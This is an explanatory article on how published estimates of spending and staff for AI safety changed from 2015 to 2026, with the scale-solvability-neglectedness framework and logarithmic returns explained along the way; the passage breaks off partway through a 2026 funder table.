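# Published neglectedness estimates for AI safety, biosecurity and nuclear security, and how they changed

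## What a neglectedness estimate measures and how it is used

A neglectedness estimate is a figure for the resources already going to a problem, usually in dollars a year or full-time workers. Charities, foundations and researchers publish these estimates to help donors and job-seekers decide where one more dollar or worker would achieve the most. A low total counts in a field's favour, on the reasoning that the first people to work on a problem take the best opportunities and leave harder ones for later arrivals. The practice is common among people who compare global catastrophic risks, meaning events that could kill a large part of humanity or bring down civilisation. AI safety (work to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI), biosecurity (work against severe pandemics and biological attacks) and nuclear security (work to make nuclear war less likely or less destructive) each have several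 published estimates.

Scarce funding alone does not make a problem a priority. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity, jokes in *How to choose which world problem to focus on* that the campaign to bring back Crystal Pepsi, a discontinued soft drink, is neglected too. Publishers of these estimates therefore consider neglectedness alongside a problem's scale and solvability. This three-factor framework began at Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Holden Karnofsky applied it to AI there in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, and judged the cause extremely high on importance, high on neglectedness and reasonable on tractability. 80,000 Hours then worked with staff of the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at Oxford, to define the factors numerically, and set out the definitions in *A framework for comparing global problems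 in terms of expected impact*.

### The three ratios

In that article scale means how much better the world would be if people solved the whole problem. Solvability is the fraction of the problem that a doubling of resources would solve, and neglectedness depends on how many resources the problem already has. The essay *Against neglectedness*, a critique of the framework, sets the definitions out as ratios. In full they are:

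- scale = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- solvability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

Multiplying scale, solvability and neglectedness gives the good done per extra dollar, because the other terms cancel. The percentage of the problem solved is the denominator of scale and the numerator of solvability, and the percentage increase in resources is the denominator of solvability and the numerator of neglectedness. The same calculation works with an extra worker in place of the extra dollar.

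A hypothetical example shows how the units combine. Suppose that solving a problem would save 100 million years of healthy life, so each 1% solved saves 1 million years. Suppose also that a 1% increase in the field's resources would solve 0.01% of the problem, and that the field now has $10 million a year. One extra dollar then increases the field's resources by 0.00001%. The product is 1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.00001, or 0.1 healthy years per dollar, which is $10 per healthy year.

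The formula is true by construction, so it cannot show that low spending makes an extra dollar more valuable. That is the case only if returns diminish. 80,000 Hours replaced its qualitative solvability score with the doubling definition in February 2017, and a reader responding to the announcement gave the example of a drug known to cost $1 billion to create. If each dollar buys an equal piece of the drug, a tenfold rise in funding makes the project ten times less neglected but also ten times more solvable, because a 1% increase is now ten times as much money. The two changes cancel, so an extra dollar is worth the same as before.

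### Why ten times the money means a tenth of the value

The usual assumption is that returns diminish logarithmically. Write S for the spending on a problem, P for the fraction of the problem solved, and k for a constant that captures how tractable the problem is. Then, up to a constant starting level,

P = k × ln S

where ln is the natural logarithm. The value of an extra dollar is the slope of this curve:

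dP/dS = k/S

Doubling spending adds the same value, k × ln 2 (about 0.69k), whatever the starting point. The value of an extra dollar, k/S, is inversely proportional to total spending S, so it falls to a tenth when spending grows tenfold.

Suppose a second problem has the same scale and tractability as the invented one above (k is 0.01 for both) but receives $100 million a year instead of $10 million. An extra dollar buys 0.1 healthy years in the poorer field and 0.01 in the richer one, so a year of healthy life costs $10 in the first and $100 in the second. This tenfold advantage holds only for small sums. A grant of $10 million would double the poorer field's funding and solve about 0.69% of its problem, at an average of roughly $14 per healthy year. The same grant to the richer field would solve about 0.095%, at roughly $105. The advantage is then about sevenfold, and it disappears once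 the poorer field has received $90 million more. A neglectedness estimate therefore applies only to the next dollar at the date of the count, and it soon goes out of date if the field is growing quickly.

The best-known argument for the logarithm comes from Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician who wrote a series of essays on the returns to research for the Future of Humanity Institute around 2014. In *Areas of endeavour*, he models a field as a collection of separate problems that differ in difficulty and benefit. He assumes that the difficulties range fairly smoothly over several orders of magnitude, that hard problems are on average no more valuable than easy ones, and that no single discovery dwarfs the rest. If a field has ten problems that cost about $1 million each, ten that cost $10 million and ten that cost $100 million, solving the first group takes $10 million, the second $100 million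 and the third $1 billion, yet each group yields about the same benefit. Each equal step of progress costs ten times as much as the last, so benefit grows logarithmically with spending.

That version assumes researchers tackle the easiest problems first. Cotton-Barratt gets a similar curve if they instead choose the problems with the most benefit relative to the resources required, as they would with perfect knowledge. If they know nothing and work on everything at once, the logarithmic curve fits less well. In a simulated field of 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last, the value of extra resources fell by a factor of only about 1.4 when the total rose from 1,000 to 2,000 units, whereas the logarithm predicts 2. With 200 problems, the factor was 1.9. Cotton-Barratt doubts that the discrepancy matters much in practice, because it arises from running out of problems, and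 real fields tend to open new questions as they grow.

*The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) adds empirical support from drug approvals, experience curves (the fall in production costs as output accumulates) and the history of research. None of this evidence comes from fields that try to prevent catastrophes, where progress is much harder to observe. 80,000 Hours calls a logarithmic returns curve the most plausible and most widely used, but allows that returns might diminish somewhat faster or slower.

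Cotton-Barratt concedes that the approximation is weakest at the beginning and end of a field. 80,000 Hours also says that returns may increase at first, while fewer than about 100 people work on an issue. This is awkward because the formula rates the smallest fields most highly.

Which spending to count in S depends on how long the results last. Malaria nets last about two years, so the relevant spending is the total for the current two-year period. A vaccine needs inventing only once, so the relevant figure is everything spent on the research so far. 80,000 Hours draws this distinction in a note, but most published estimates are annual. On an annual count, two fields with equal budgets this year look equally neglected even if one is decades older. Efforts to prevent nuclear war go back to the 1950s and efforts to reduce AI risk are much more recent, so AI safety would look more neglected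 relative to nuclear security on a cumulative count than on an annual one.

### The 80,000 Hours points table

Spending differs so much between problems that raw ratios are awkward to use. 80,000 Hours contrasts about $300 billion a year for global health with less than $100 million for fighting factory farming. It therefore used a logarithmic scale, on which two extra points mean ten times more neglected. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so readers could add the scores for neglectedness, scale (out of 16) and solvability (out of 8) instead of multiplying ratios.

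| Score | Direct annual spending | Full-time staff | Active supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | $100,000 or less | 1 or fewer | 1,000 or fewer |
| 10 | $1 million | 10 | 10,000 |
| 8 | $10 million | 100 | 100,000 |
| 6 | $100 million | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 4 | $1 billion | 10,000 | 10 million |
| 2 | $10 billion | 100,000 | 100 million |
| 0 | $100 billion | 1 million | 1 billion |

For spending between the rows, the money column's score works out to 22 minus twice the base-10 logarithm of annual dollars. Robert Wiblin entered $10 million for AI in 2017, which gives a score of 8. Each row implies annual spending of $100,000 per full-time worker, so in a field where each worker costs $300,000, the money score is about one point lower than the staff score.

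When the columns give different scores, the rule is to take the lowest, since that is where most of the resources are. The article's example is a problem with $10 billion a year and 1,000 staff, which it scores as 4, although the score from the table should be 2. 80,000 Hours was also reluctant to give very high scores, so unless someone had searched thoroughly, it assumed that at least $1 million was going to any problem, which caps the score at 10.

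A twofold error in a spending estimate shifts the neglectedness score by only 0.6 points, and a tenfold error shifts it by 2. 80,000 Hours treated a gap of 3 points or less between two problems' summed scores as a close call and had reasonable confidence only in gaps of 4 or more. If neglectedness alone accounted for a 4-point gap, funding would differ a hundredfold. A quite rough spending estimate could therefore still serve its original purpose, but it could not separate two fields whose budgets differ by a factor of three.

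80,000 Hours stopped publishing numerical scores sometime between 2020 and August 2022. Sadoff's *Artificial Intelligence as an Effective Altruism Cause Area*, a student article of May 2020, still quoted scores for AI, though it may have taken them from a page that 80,000 Hours no longer maintained. By 29 August 2022, when Benjamin Hilton announced a new profile of the problem, *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, the entry for neglectedness gave a sum of money and no score. Arden Koehler, then the site's director, explained the change in a reply to the forum post *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank*. Koehler wrote that the rough calculations behind the scores did not drive the staff's views, and that the numbers gave a misleading impression of precision. 80,000 Hours now ranks problems by judgement, but it still considers the three factors and cites spending and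 headcounts in its arguments.

### What goes into the total

Every estimate needs a counting boundary, a rule for which organisations, budgets or people to include. The hardest cases involve work that helps with a problem but has a different aim. For example, few laboratories set out to stop ageing, but much ordinary biomedical research is relevant to it. 80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort, by people who are consciously working on the problem, and accounts for indirect effort in the solvability score.

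In principle, the choice of which spending to count makes no difference to the answer. Suppose a field has $10 million of direct spending, and other work does as much good as a further $90 million, for an effective total of $100 million. Counting only the direct spending makes the field look ten times more neglected. But raising direct spending by 1% raises the effective total by only 0.1%, so solvability is ten times lower and the product is the same. When someone quotes the direct spending figure alone, there is no lower solvability estimate to offset the narrower count. The definition of the problem also has to be consistent across the estimates. Malaria will look more pressing than global health as a whole, and a scale figure for one should never be combined with a spending figure for the other.

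Published totals also differ in whose money they include. Philanthropic spending covers only foundations and private donors, while all-source spending adds governments and companies. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* gives both kinds of figure for pandemics and climate change. Philanthropists spend about $1 billion a year on preventing pandemics and $6–10 billion on climate change, which makes pandemics six to ten times more neglected. From all sources, climate initiatives receive about $1.6 trillion and efforts to reduce the chance of the worst pandemics probably receive less than $10 billion, a ratio of at least 160. The all-source ratio is higher partly because the climate total includes all climate finance, while the pandemic total includes only work aimed at the worst pandemics.

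The right measure depends on the use. A foundation choosing among grants may care most about what other donors have not funded, particularly where governments will not pay for the work. Someone assessing the world's total effort needs the figure that covers all sources.

Quality-adjusted spending is total spending multiplied by an analyst's estimate of the fraction that reduces the risk in question. If a health agency spends $2 billion a year on preparing for outbreaks, and an analyst judges that 5% of the work would help against a pandemic severe enough to threaten civilisation, the quality-adjusted figure is $100 million. The budget is a matter of record, but the 5% is an opinion, and an analyst who preferred 10% would report $200 million.

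Counts of people usually come in full-time equivalents (FTE), where one FTE is one person's full-time work or the same amount split among part-timers. A think tank with one full-time nuclear analyst and two half-time ones has three analysts and two FTE. As with money, the total depends on which work is included. In 2026, the 80,000 Hours site gave a figure of around 1,000 people working on AI alignment and control, while its list of pressing problems gave fewer than 10,000 working to reduce the risks of AI. The second figure covers a wider set of risks, so the two are compatible, but they could be almost two points apart on the old table.

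### Who publishes the estimates

80,000 Hours has published figures for all three fields in its problem profiles, articles that rate global problems by scale, neglectedness and solvability. In April 2025 it decided to concentrate on the transition to advanced AI, and it warns that its views on problems unrelated to AI are unlikely to stay current. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, compared spending on several risks with everyday expenditure in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's long-term future. Coefficient Giving, whose main funders are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, publishes assessments of causes and records of its own grants, and other people's counts draw heavily on the grant records. Founders Pledge, a charity whose members are entrepreneurs who promise part of their proceeds to good causes, publishes research reports to guide that giving. Longview Philanthropy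 advises large donors and runs funds for work on catastrophic risks. The remaining estimates come from independent authors on two discussion sites, the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, who typically add up grants or staff lists one organisation at a time.

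## AI safety estimates from 2015 to early 2023

In 2015 so few groups worked on catastrophic risks from AI that a funder could list most of them. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) made such a list, an early attempt to size the field, while deciding whether to enter it. Its 2015 review named one large donor, Elon Musk, who had given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run non-profit in Boston, to pass on to researchers. The review also listed five organisations, three of which were too new to have financial figures. Of the other two, the Future of Humanity Institute had a budget of about $1 million in 2013, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that does mathematical research on AI safety, raised $1.24 million in 2014.

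The review gives no total, and adding up its figures would not produce a usable one. The Future of Humanity Institute's budget covered many risks besides AI, the MIRI figure is donations received rather than money spent, and Musk's gift was for a three-year programme. The review also omits safety research inside AI companies. It reports that the Future of Life Institute received about 300 applications asking for nearly $100 million, ten times what Musk had given. This suggests unmet demand for funding, but does not show how far the projects would have reduced the risk.

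80,000 Hours' *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* (2016), which announced the first AI problem profile, put total funding at "well under $10 million a year" but gave no method. Karnofsky's case that year for making AI a priority at Open Philanthropy gave no total. Musk had by then turned to OpenAI, then a non-profit research company, and Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on a similar scale.

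### Farquhar's survey of spending

Sebastian Farquhar's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (Centre for Effective Altruism, 2017) adds up, year by year, the budgets of organisations explicitly trying to reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) from machine superintelligence. An organisation qualified if it described itself as focused on AI safety or if people in the field pointed it out. If only part of its work was relevant, Farquhar estimated the share from its mix of projects. The survey leaves out computer scientists who worked on verification, auditing or transparency for other reasons, along with anyone working on near-term AI policy. Farquhar explains that the relevance of mainstream computer science is much harder to assess and its budgets are much harder to find.

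Farquhar tried to count money in the year the work took place, not the year a funder announced the grant. For the Future of Life Institute's grants, Farquhar assumes that researchers spent nothing in 2015, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later, because money takes months to pass through a university's administration. Musk's whole gift, if counted in 2015, would have been three times Farquhar's estimate of what the entire field spent that year.

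| Spending, $ million | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research in universities | 0 | 0 | 1.22 |
| Technical research in companies | 0 | 0.70 | 1.60 |
| Technical research in non-profits | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.84 |
| Strategy | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.50 |
| Ethics, outreach and other (total minus the rows above) | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Total | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.56 |

Spending almost doubled in 2015 and doubled again in 2016. In 2014, MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute did nearly all the work. In 2016, more than 50 organisations had some kind of AI safety programme, and MIRI's budget alone matched the whole field's 2014 spending. University research accounts for over a third of the growth in 2016. Most of its funding came through the Future of Life Institute, so the estimate of that growth depends heavily on the assumed spending schedule. The article puts the growth in strategy budgets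 at about 20% in 2016, but the figures in its table imply 61%.

Company spending is the least reliable row. Farquhar asked researchers inside and outside the companies how much time individuals gave to safety, then multiplied by a rough $300,000 per researcher, meant to include overheads and computing. At that rate, the 2016 figure of $1.6 million covers just over five full-time researchers for a year. But Farquhar also reports that Google DeepMind, probably the largest company team, ended 2016 with three to four full-time equivalents, most of whom had only just joined, and that OpenAI and Google Brain had between 0.5 and 1.5. The 2016 company figure therefore looks somewhat high.

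Some of the growth in spending also came from paying the same researchers more. Several key researchers moved from MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute to DeepMind and OpenAI, and Farquhar estimates that moving from a lightly funded non-profit to OpenAI could raise a person's recorded cost roughly tenfold. Farquhar allows that a researcher might conceivably be ten times more valuable at DeepMind, but total spending is not evidence either way.

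The article's chart puts the 2017 forecast at $10.5 million, but later authors, including Stephen McAleese in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, usually cite about $9 million. Most of the gap may come from the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation that had not published its plans. Farquhar assumed, only for the charts, that it would spend $1 million, and without that sum the forecast is $9.5 million. The $10.5 million and $9 million figures both leave out the next round of Future of Life Institute grants and a research centre that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was about to open. Farquhar called the 2017 data "a very loose guess".

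A count of grants would have given higher figures for the same years. *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* reports that Open Philanthropy had awarded a total of about $7.5 million for AI risk by September 2016, more than Farquhar estimated the whole field spent that year. The *Timeline of AI safety* records that Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI and $3.75 million to MIRI in 2017, together more than three times Farquhar's forecast for the whole field.

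### Fewer than 100 people

In a fuller profile of the problem that 80,000 Hours published in 2017, Wiblin estimated that fewer than 100 people worldwide were working on how to make AI safe. The summary table rounds annual funding to $10 million, but the text gives $9 million for 2017 and $3 million for 2015, close to Farquhar's numbers. On the points table, a staff of 100 and this level of funding both score 8 out of 12 for neglectedness.

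The profile compares the $9 million with two larger budgets. Companies and governments spent over 100 times as much on speeding up AI, and 26,000 times as much (about $234 billion) went to biomedical research. Neither ratio is part of the neglectedness formula. Wiblin made the usual argument that extra work achieves more in a small field because returns diminish as a field grows. But AI safety had fewer than 100 people, which by 80,000 Hours' own rule of thumb was small enough for returns to still be rising. If so, the small total was weaker evidence than the score implied that each extra worker would be highly valuable.

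Wiblin also reported a surplus of funding and a shortage of researchers. Donors and job-seekers should therefore have interpreted the score of 8 differently, because an extra dollar was worth less than usual when the field could not find enough people to hire.

Sadoff objected in 2020 that spending 100 times as much on developing AI does not show that the $9 million is insufficient, because the cost of good policy varies enormously and spending in a parallel field is a poor benchmark for it. This criticism of the 100-to-1 comparison is correct, but it weakens the score less, because the framework measures the value of the next dollar rather than whether current spending is enough. That value also depends on solvability, for which the profile's judgement was that doubling the effort would reduce the risk by around 1%. Sadoff considered 1% negligible. A 1% reduction in a risk of extinction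 could still be very valuable, but the funding data do not support an estimate of 1% over one of 0.1%.

### The $50 million for 2020

Benjamin Hilton's 2022 rewrite, *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, replaced these figures with around $50 million spent on reducing the worst risks from AI in 2020. The most likely source is 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021), a study by its co-founder Benjamin Todd of how effective altruism (a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good) divides its money and people. But the study's table gives $40 million for 2019, and the study has no data for 2020. Hilton's number implies that spending grew by a quarter in one year.

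Todd's $40 million figure for AI combines an average of recorded grants with a rough estimate of other donations. For the grants, Todd used Open Philanthropy's public database, averaged each cause's share over 2017–2019 because the grants are large, irregular and often last three years or more, and made minor adjustments. Open Philanthropy accounted for about $260 million of the $416 million that the movement gave to all causes. For other donors to long-term causes and to the movement itself, Todd added up the medium-sized ones that came to mind, rounded up to $30 million a year, and divided the total among causes by impression. Todd had not checked the figures with the people involved and asked readers to treat them all as extremely rough.

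The single $30 million grant to OpenAI contributes $10 million a year to the average, a quarter of the AI total, unless Todd's adjustments removed it. OpenAI was building advanced AI as well as studying its safety, so a stricter analyst might have counted only part of the grant.

Todd and Farquhar also counted different sources of spending. Todd excluded donors who do not give explicitly under the banner of effective altruism, and his method does not count AI companies' spending on their own safety teams or government research grants. Farquhar included company teams, which made up about a quarter of the 2016 total. The field certainly grew between 2016 and 2019, but dividing $40 million by $6.56 million does not measure how much it grew. Hilton's phrase "spent on reducing the worst risks" suggests a total from all sources, but the figure covers only philanthropic spending from the effective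 altruism movement.

To estimate spending on AI development for the profile, Hilton took DeepMind's 2020 expenses, around £1 billion, guessed that the company accounted for a tenth of the work on advancing AI, and arrived at roughly £10 billion a year, within a range of $1 billion to $340 billion. A footnote adds that even $1 billion would be around 100 times the amount spent on reducing the risks, but $1 billion is only 20 times $50 million. A ratio of 100 would fit 2017 funding, so the sentence may have survived from an older draft. With Hilton's central guess, the ratio is still above 200.

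Todd also estimated that 430 people worked on AI in 2019. In a survey of the movement that year, AI accounted for 18% of the most engaged respondents' work, after an adjustment for those who named several causes, and Todd applied that share to about 2,300 people. A correction from October 2021 leaves it unclear whether those 2,300 had rated their engagement 5 out of 5 or either 4 or 5. Respondents also decided for themselves what counted as working on AI, which helps to explain why Todd's figure for 2019 is higher than the one Hilton published three years later.

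### From 300 to 400 full-time equivalents

In August 2022, Hilton first estimated that 300 people were working directly on reducing the chance of an AI-related existential catastrophe, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 to 1,500. Hilton made the estimate in three or four hours by going through AI Watch, a database of people and organisations in the field, and judging what proportion of each organisation's listed staff did relevant work. AI Watch could miss organisations, count one person twice or list people who had left, and many of the decisions about relevance were subjective.

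A reader asked how the field could still have only 300 people after most of a decade near the top of the movement's agenda. Hilton first cited the strict definition, which excluded people still training for the work and someone who had written a long profile about AI risk. Hilton also mentioned a shortage of senior people to mentor others. If this shortage held the field back, extra funding would have increased the headcount slowly.

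On 19 December 2022 the profile's figure became 400, with an interval of 200 to 1,000. In *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, Hilton (2023) described the new method, which took about two days and combined three estimates. One came from a new review of AI Watch. The other two adapted existing counts by Gavin Leech and by McAleese, whose 2022 headcount was broken down by organisation. The table shows Hilton's central figures with their 90% intervals; the last row and last column are calculated from these.

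| Starting point | Technical safety (FTE) | Governance and strategy (FTE) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Watch | 196 (76–536) | 151 (51–359) | 347 |
| Leech | 580 (125–1,848) | 100 (48–268) | 680 |
| McAleese | 267 (110–552) | 81 (36–193) | 348 |
| Geometric mean | 312 | 107 | 419 |

The geometric mean of the three numbers is about 420 people, which Hilton rounded to 400, with three-quarters of them in technical work. A geometric mean of three numbers is the cube root of their product. It gives a single high value less influence than an ordinary average, which would have been about 460.

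Leech's count is the outlier because it includes academics. Hilton kept Leech's approach of counting a proportion of all academic computer science as relevant, but changed the proportion to suit the narrower definition and added an allowance for other disciplines. According to McAleese's overview, the argument for including academics is that universities publish a great deal on transparency, robustness and safe machine learning, so even a heavily discounted share could match the contribution of effective altruism. The result is very sensitive to the discount, which probably explains why the top of the technical range is 15 times the bottom, compared with five times for the estimate based on McAleese's list.

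Hilton counted staff at AI companies only if their own work was directly about existential risk. The count excluded machine-learning engineers who built systems mainly for other purposes, even if safety researchers might use those systems. It also excluded AI ethics, broader safety work and efforts to prevent wars between great powers, though these might reduce the danger indirectly. Hilton separately estimated that about 800 people worked in complementary roles, using the ratio of researchers to all staff in AI Watch. The interval around that estimate is very wide, from 2 to 2,357, but including the central figure would triple the headcount.

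Hilton attributes the rise from 300 to 400 to a better estimate rather than a notable change in the number of researchers. The component estimates support this. The count from AI Watch, the only source for the first figure, was 347 in the second version. Averaging it with the McAleese-based estimate gives about 340, and the total reaches 420 only when Leech's estimate, which includes academics, is added. Some hiring must have happened in the four months between the two versions, but growth of a third in that time is implausible, and the original interval contained the whole of the new one. The rise since 2017, however, from fewer than 100 to around 400, is too large for definitions alone to explain easily, particularly as Hilton's were strict.

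The profile's $50 million is for 2020, while its count of 400 people is for 2022 and includes company staff and academics whom effective altruist donors did not pay. Dividing the first figure by the second therefore would not give a valid cost per worker.

Hilton thought more work on the estimate would not change anyone's decisions, since a field of 300 people and one of 400 are both highly neglected. The difference is a quarter of a point on the old points table. A reader named Sanjay replied that readers could not tell from the profile whether 80,000 Hours wanted the 400 to become 500 or 500,000. Sadoff had found much the same omission in the funding figure. In 2025 McAleese suggested at least a few thousand, by analogy with the resources that similar problems had needed. In 2026 the 80,000 Hours profile *Loss of control* still gave around 400 people for 2022, and added only that the number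 had probably grown.

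## AI safety estimates since 2023

By 2023 a handful of grantmakers supplied most of the outside money for AI safety and published their awards, so an analyst could estimate the field's funding by adding up the awards in grant databases. McAleese's overview uses this method. It covers research on risks from advanced AI, particularly existential risks, and leaves out work on fairness, privacy, disinformation and the labour market. McAleese updated the figures in January 2025 to include 2024.

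The largest sources of AI safety funding in 2023 were Open Philanthropy, at about $46 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), at about $30 million. SFF's money comes mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which made small grants to individuals and new projects, added $4.3 million. McAleese judged that about two-thirds of the LTFF's grants went to AI safety and counted only that share. Open Philanthropy had supplied about 40% of the LTFF's income in 2022, so McAleese subtracted its grants to the fund to avoid counting the same money twice.

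McAleese records each grant in the year it was awarded, even if it pays for several years of work. Farquhar tried to record money when researchers spent it, so the two series are not fully comparable. Dating by award also produces misleading peaks. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund awarded about $32 million to AI safety before its backer, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, went bankrupt, and some recipients may never have received the money. McAleese left out a $665 million cryptocurrency donation to the Future of Life Institute in 2021, which was about twice what Open Philanthropy had given to AI safety in total.

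### The cost of company safety teams

Grant databases miss the safety researchers whom AI companies employ directly. McAleese estimated what those teams would cost if they worked for non-profits:

team cost = number of safety staff × average gross salary × 2

The factor of two covers payroll taxes, benefits, offices, travel and computing. McAleese based it on the tax returns of two non-profits. Total expenses were 1.6 times wages at MIRI and 3.3 times wages at Redwood Research, a technical research group.

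| Company | Safety staff | Median salary | Cost per person | Estimated total, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 5–20 | $200,000 | $400,000 | 1.6–15 |
| OpenAI | 5–20 | $290,000 | $600,000 | 2.9–20 |
| Anthropic | 10–40 | $360,000 | $600,000 | 6.2–32 |
| Conjecture (a start-up founded in 2022) | 5–15 | $150,000 | $300,000 | 1.2–5.5 |

The combined estimate is $32 million a year, with a range of $19–54 million. McAleese used a modelling tool that works with ranges, but multiplying the midpoint of each team size by the cost per person gives nearly the same answer, $30.5 million. The staff numbers are guesses, and the ratio of cost per person to salary affects the estimate almost as much. MIRI's ratio would give about $26 million and Redwood's about $53 million. The higher ratio may be more realistic, since McAleese expects companies to spend much more on computing than non-profits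 do. The Anthropic row doesn't follow the formula, because its cost per person is only 1.67 times the salary. Using twice the salary, as the formula does, would add about $3 million at the midpoint.

McAleese's later staff list, from 2025, has 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 10 at Conjecture. At the same cost per person, the four teams together would cost $48 million a year.

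### Two totals for 2024

McAleese's total for 2024 is $111.2 million. Before the year's grant data were available, a LessWrong commenter combined the overview with a few other sources and reached $189 million. The table compares the two lists item by item, in millions of dollars.

| Source of money | McAleese | Commenter | Commenter minus McAleese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 63.6 | 80 | 16.4 |
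| SFF or Jaan Tallinn | 13.2 | 20 | 6.8 |
| Future of Life Institute | 5 | 30 | 25 |
| Safety teams in AI companies | not included | 30 | 30 |
| UK Foundation Model Taskforce | not included | 20 | 20 |
| US National Science Foundation | 10 | 5 | −5 |
| OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants | 9.9 | not included | −9.9 |
| AI Safety Fund (set up by AI companies) | 3 | not included | −3 |
| LTFF | 4 | 2 | −2 |
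| Smaller funds and donors | 2.5 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Total | 111.2 | 189 | 77.8 |

Company teams and the UK taskforce account for $50 million, almost two-thirds of the gap. The company figure is McAleese's own estimate, rounded down. McAleese left it out of the 2024 table because that table lists grants. The British government had announced £100 million for the taskforce in April 2023, but the commenter did not know how many years the money was meant to last and entered $20 million.

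Another $25 million of the difference comes from the Future of Life Institute. The commenter supposed that the institute could sell half of its cryptocurrency and give away the proceeds over ten years. A comment under the table expressed doubt that it would spend close to $30 million in 2024. McAleese's $5 million figure is based on the grant programmes the institute announced that year. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated digest of funders, lists $7.08 million in grants from the institute for 2025, which suggests that the lower figure was closer.

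McAleese's table also contains a small overlap. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million of the $20 million that the National Science Foundation (NSF) planned to spend on AI safety over 2023 and 2024. If it paid half each year, $2.5 million of the NSF's $10 million for 2024 could also be in Open Philanthropy's row. Neither total includes other university research. The commenter's table has a row for it but no amount. McAleese's best guess for this research was $1 million a year, with bounds of $220,000 and $64 million.

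Both lists understated their largest item. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the organisation committed $168 million in 2024 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people for the field). That is more than two and a half times McAleese's $63.6 million. The categories may differ, but missing records probably explain part of the gap, since the public grants database omits some awards and adds others months late. Substituting the $168 million raises McAleese's total to about $216 million, and adding the company teams raises it to about $248 million. SFF's figure may also be too low, since its website now shows $41 million for 2024, whereas McAleese found $19.9 million in grants for all causes. A total compiled from public databases in January is therefore better read as a minimum for the previous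 year.

### From 400 to 1,100 people

McAleese has also estimated how many people work on AI safety. The 2022 estimate was about 300 full-time equivalents in technical research and 100 in other work, such as policy, governance and advocacy. By September 2025, the estimates had risen to about 600 and 500, or 1,100 in total.

For the new count, McAleese used web searches and an AI research tool to find organisations, then visited their websites and estimated how many staff worked on AI safety. For organisations with a broader remit, McAleese guessed the relevant fraction. The lists contain 68 active technical organisations with 620 full-time equivalents and 45 non-technical ones with 489. An exponential curve fitted to 2010–2025 gives annual growth of 24% in technical organisations and 21% in their staff, so the technical workforce doubles in a little under four years. McAleese's earlier model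 had predicted 484 technical staff for 2025, about 22% below the new estimate.

The growth rate for staff may be too low. McAleese lists one staff figure and a founding year for each organisation, so the curve apparently counts each organisation at its present size from the start. Anthropic's 40 people, for example, would count from 2021, which would overstate the earlier workforce. Comparing the 2022 and 2025 estimates directly gives growth of about 27% a year for technical staff and 70% for non-technical staff.

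The 70% figure has a different weakness. Of the 489 non-technical staff on the 2025 list, 294 work at organisations that already existed in 2022, but McAleese's estimate for 2022 was only about 100. Those organisations may have nearly tripled in size, but more likely the earlier count missed some of them or used a narrower definition. For instance, the 2025 list includes the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which study the effects of AI on society more broadly.

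Readers found both overcounting and omissions. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, which McAleese had entered at 25, thought perhaps a quarter of its work concerned advanced AI. Apart Research appears twice in the technical list, once with 10 staff and once with 40. Several readers thought the omissions outweighed such errors, and one said dozens of organisations were missing. An academic who works on technical safety argued that McAleese had really counted people at AI safety organisations, and had missed university researchers who do the same work without using the label. The academic suggested looking at Chinese research institutes and American "responsible AI" centres. McAleese agreed that the count was only a proxy for the size of the field.

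80,000 Hours took up this objection in its profile *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*. It cites the 2022 estimate of 300 people and the figure of 1,100, and says even the latter may be an undercount because it includes only organisations that describe their work as AI safety. 80,000 Hours estimates that "a few thousand" people work on major AI risks, a judgement for which it publishes no calculation. This estimate also uses a broader definition than the 300 did. Hilton had counted only direct work on existential risk, while the profile notes that not all of the few thousand focus on AI systems that seek power. Much of the increase from 300 to a few thousand therefore reflects the change in definition.

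The 2026 overview article *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems* repeats the estimate. Neither article gives a spending total when arguing that the problem is neglected, although the 2022 profile did. They compare headcounts instead, citing the 3,000–4,000 employees of the Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity, and the more than 8,000 at the World Health Organization. According to a note in the overview, some problems, such as factory farming, are more neglected in absolute terms, but AI risks rank higher in large part because of their potential scale.

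### The 2026 funder digest

The most detailed source on recent spending is the digest from Manifund, a platform where people post funding proposals and donors choose which to fund. The digest first appeared in the summer of 2026. The table gives the figures from the 1 November edition, in millions of dollars. Manifund does not publish totals, so the last row gives the sum of each column.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026, expected | Basis for the 2026 figure |
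|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | The funder's forecast |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Estimate from grants in preparation |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Target in a withdrawn job advertisement |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | Upper limit of a plan for several causes |
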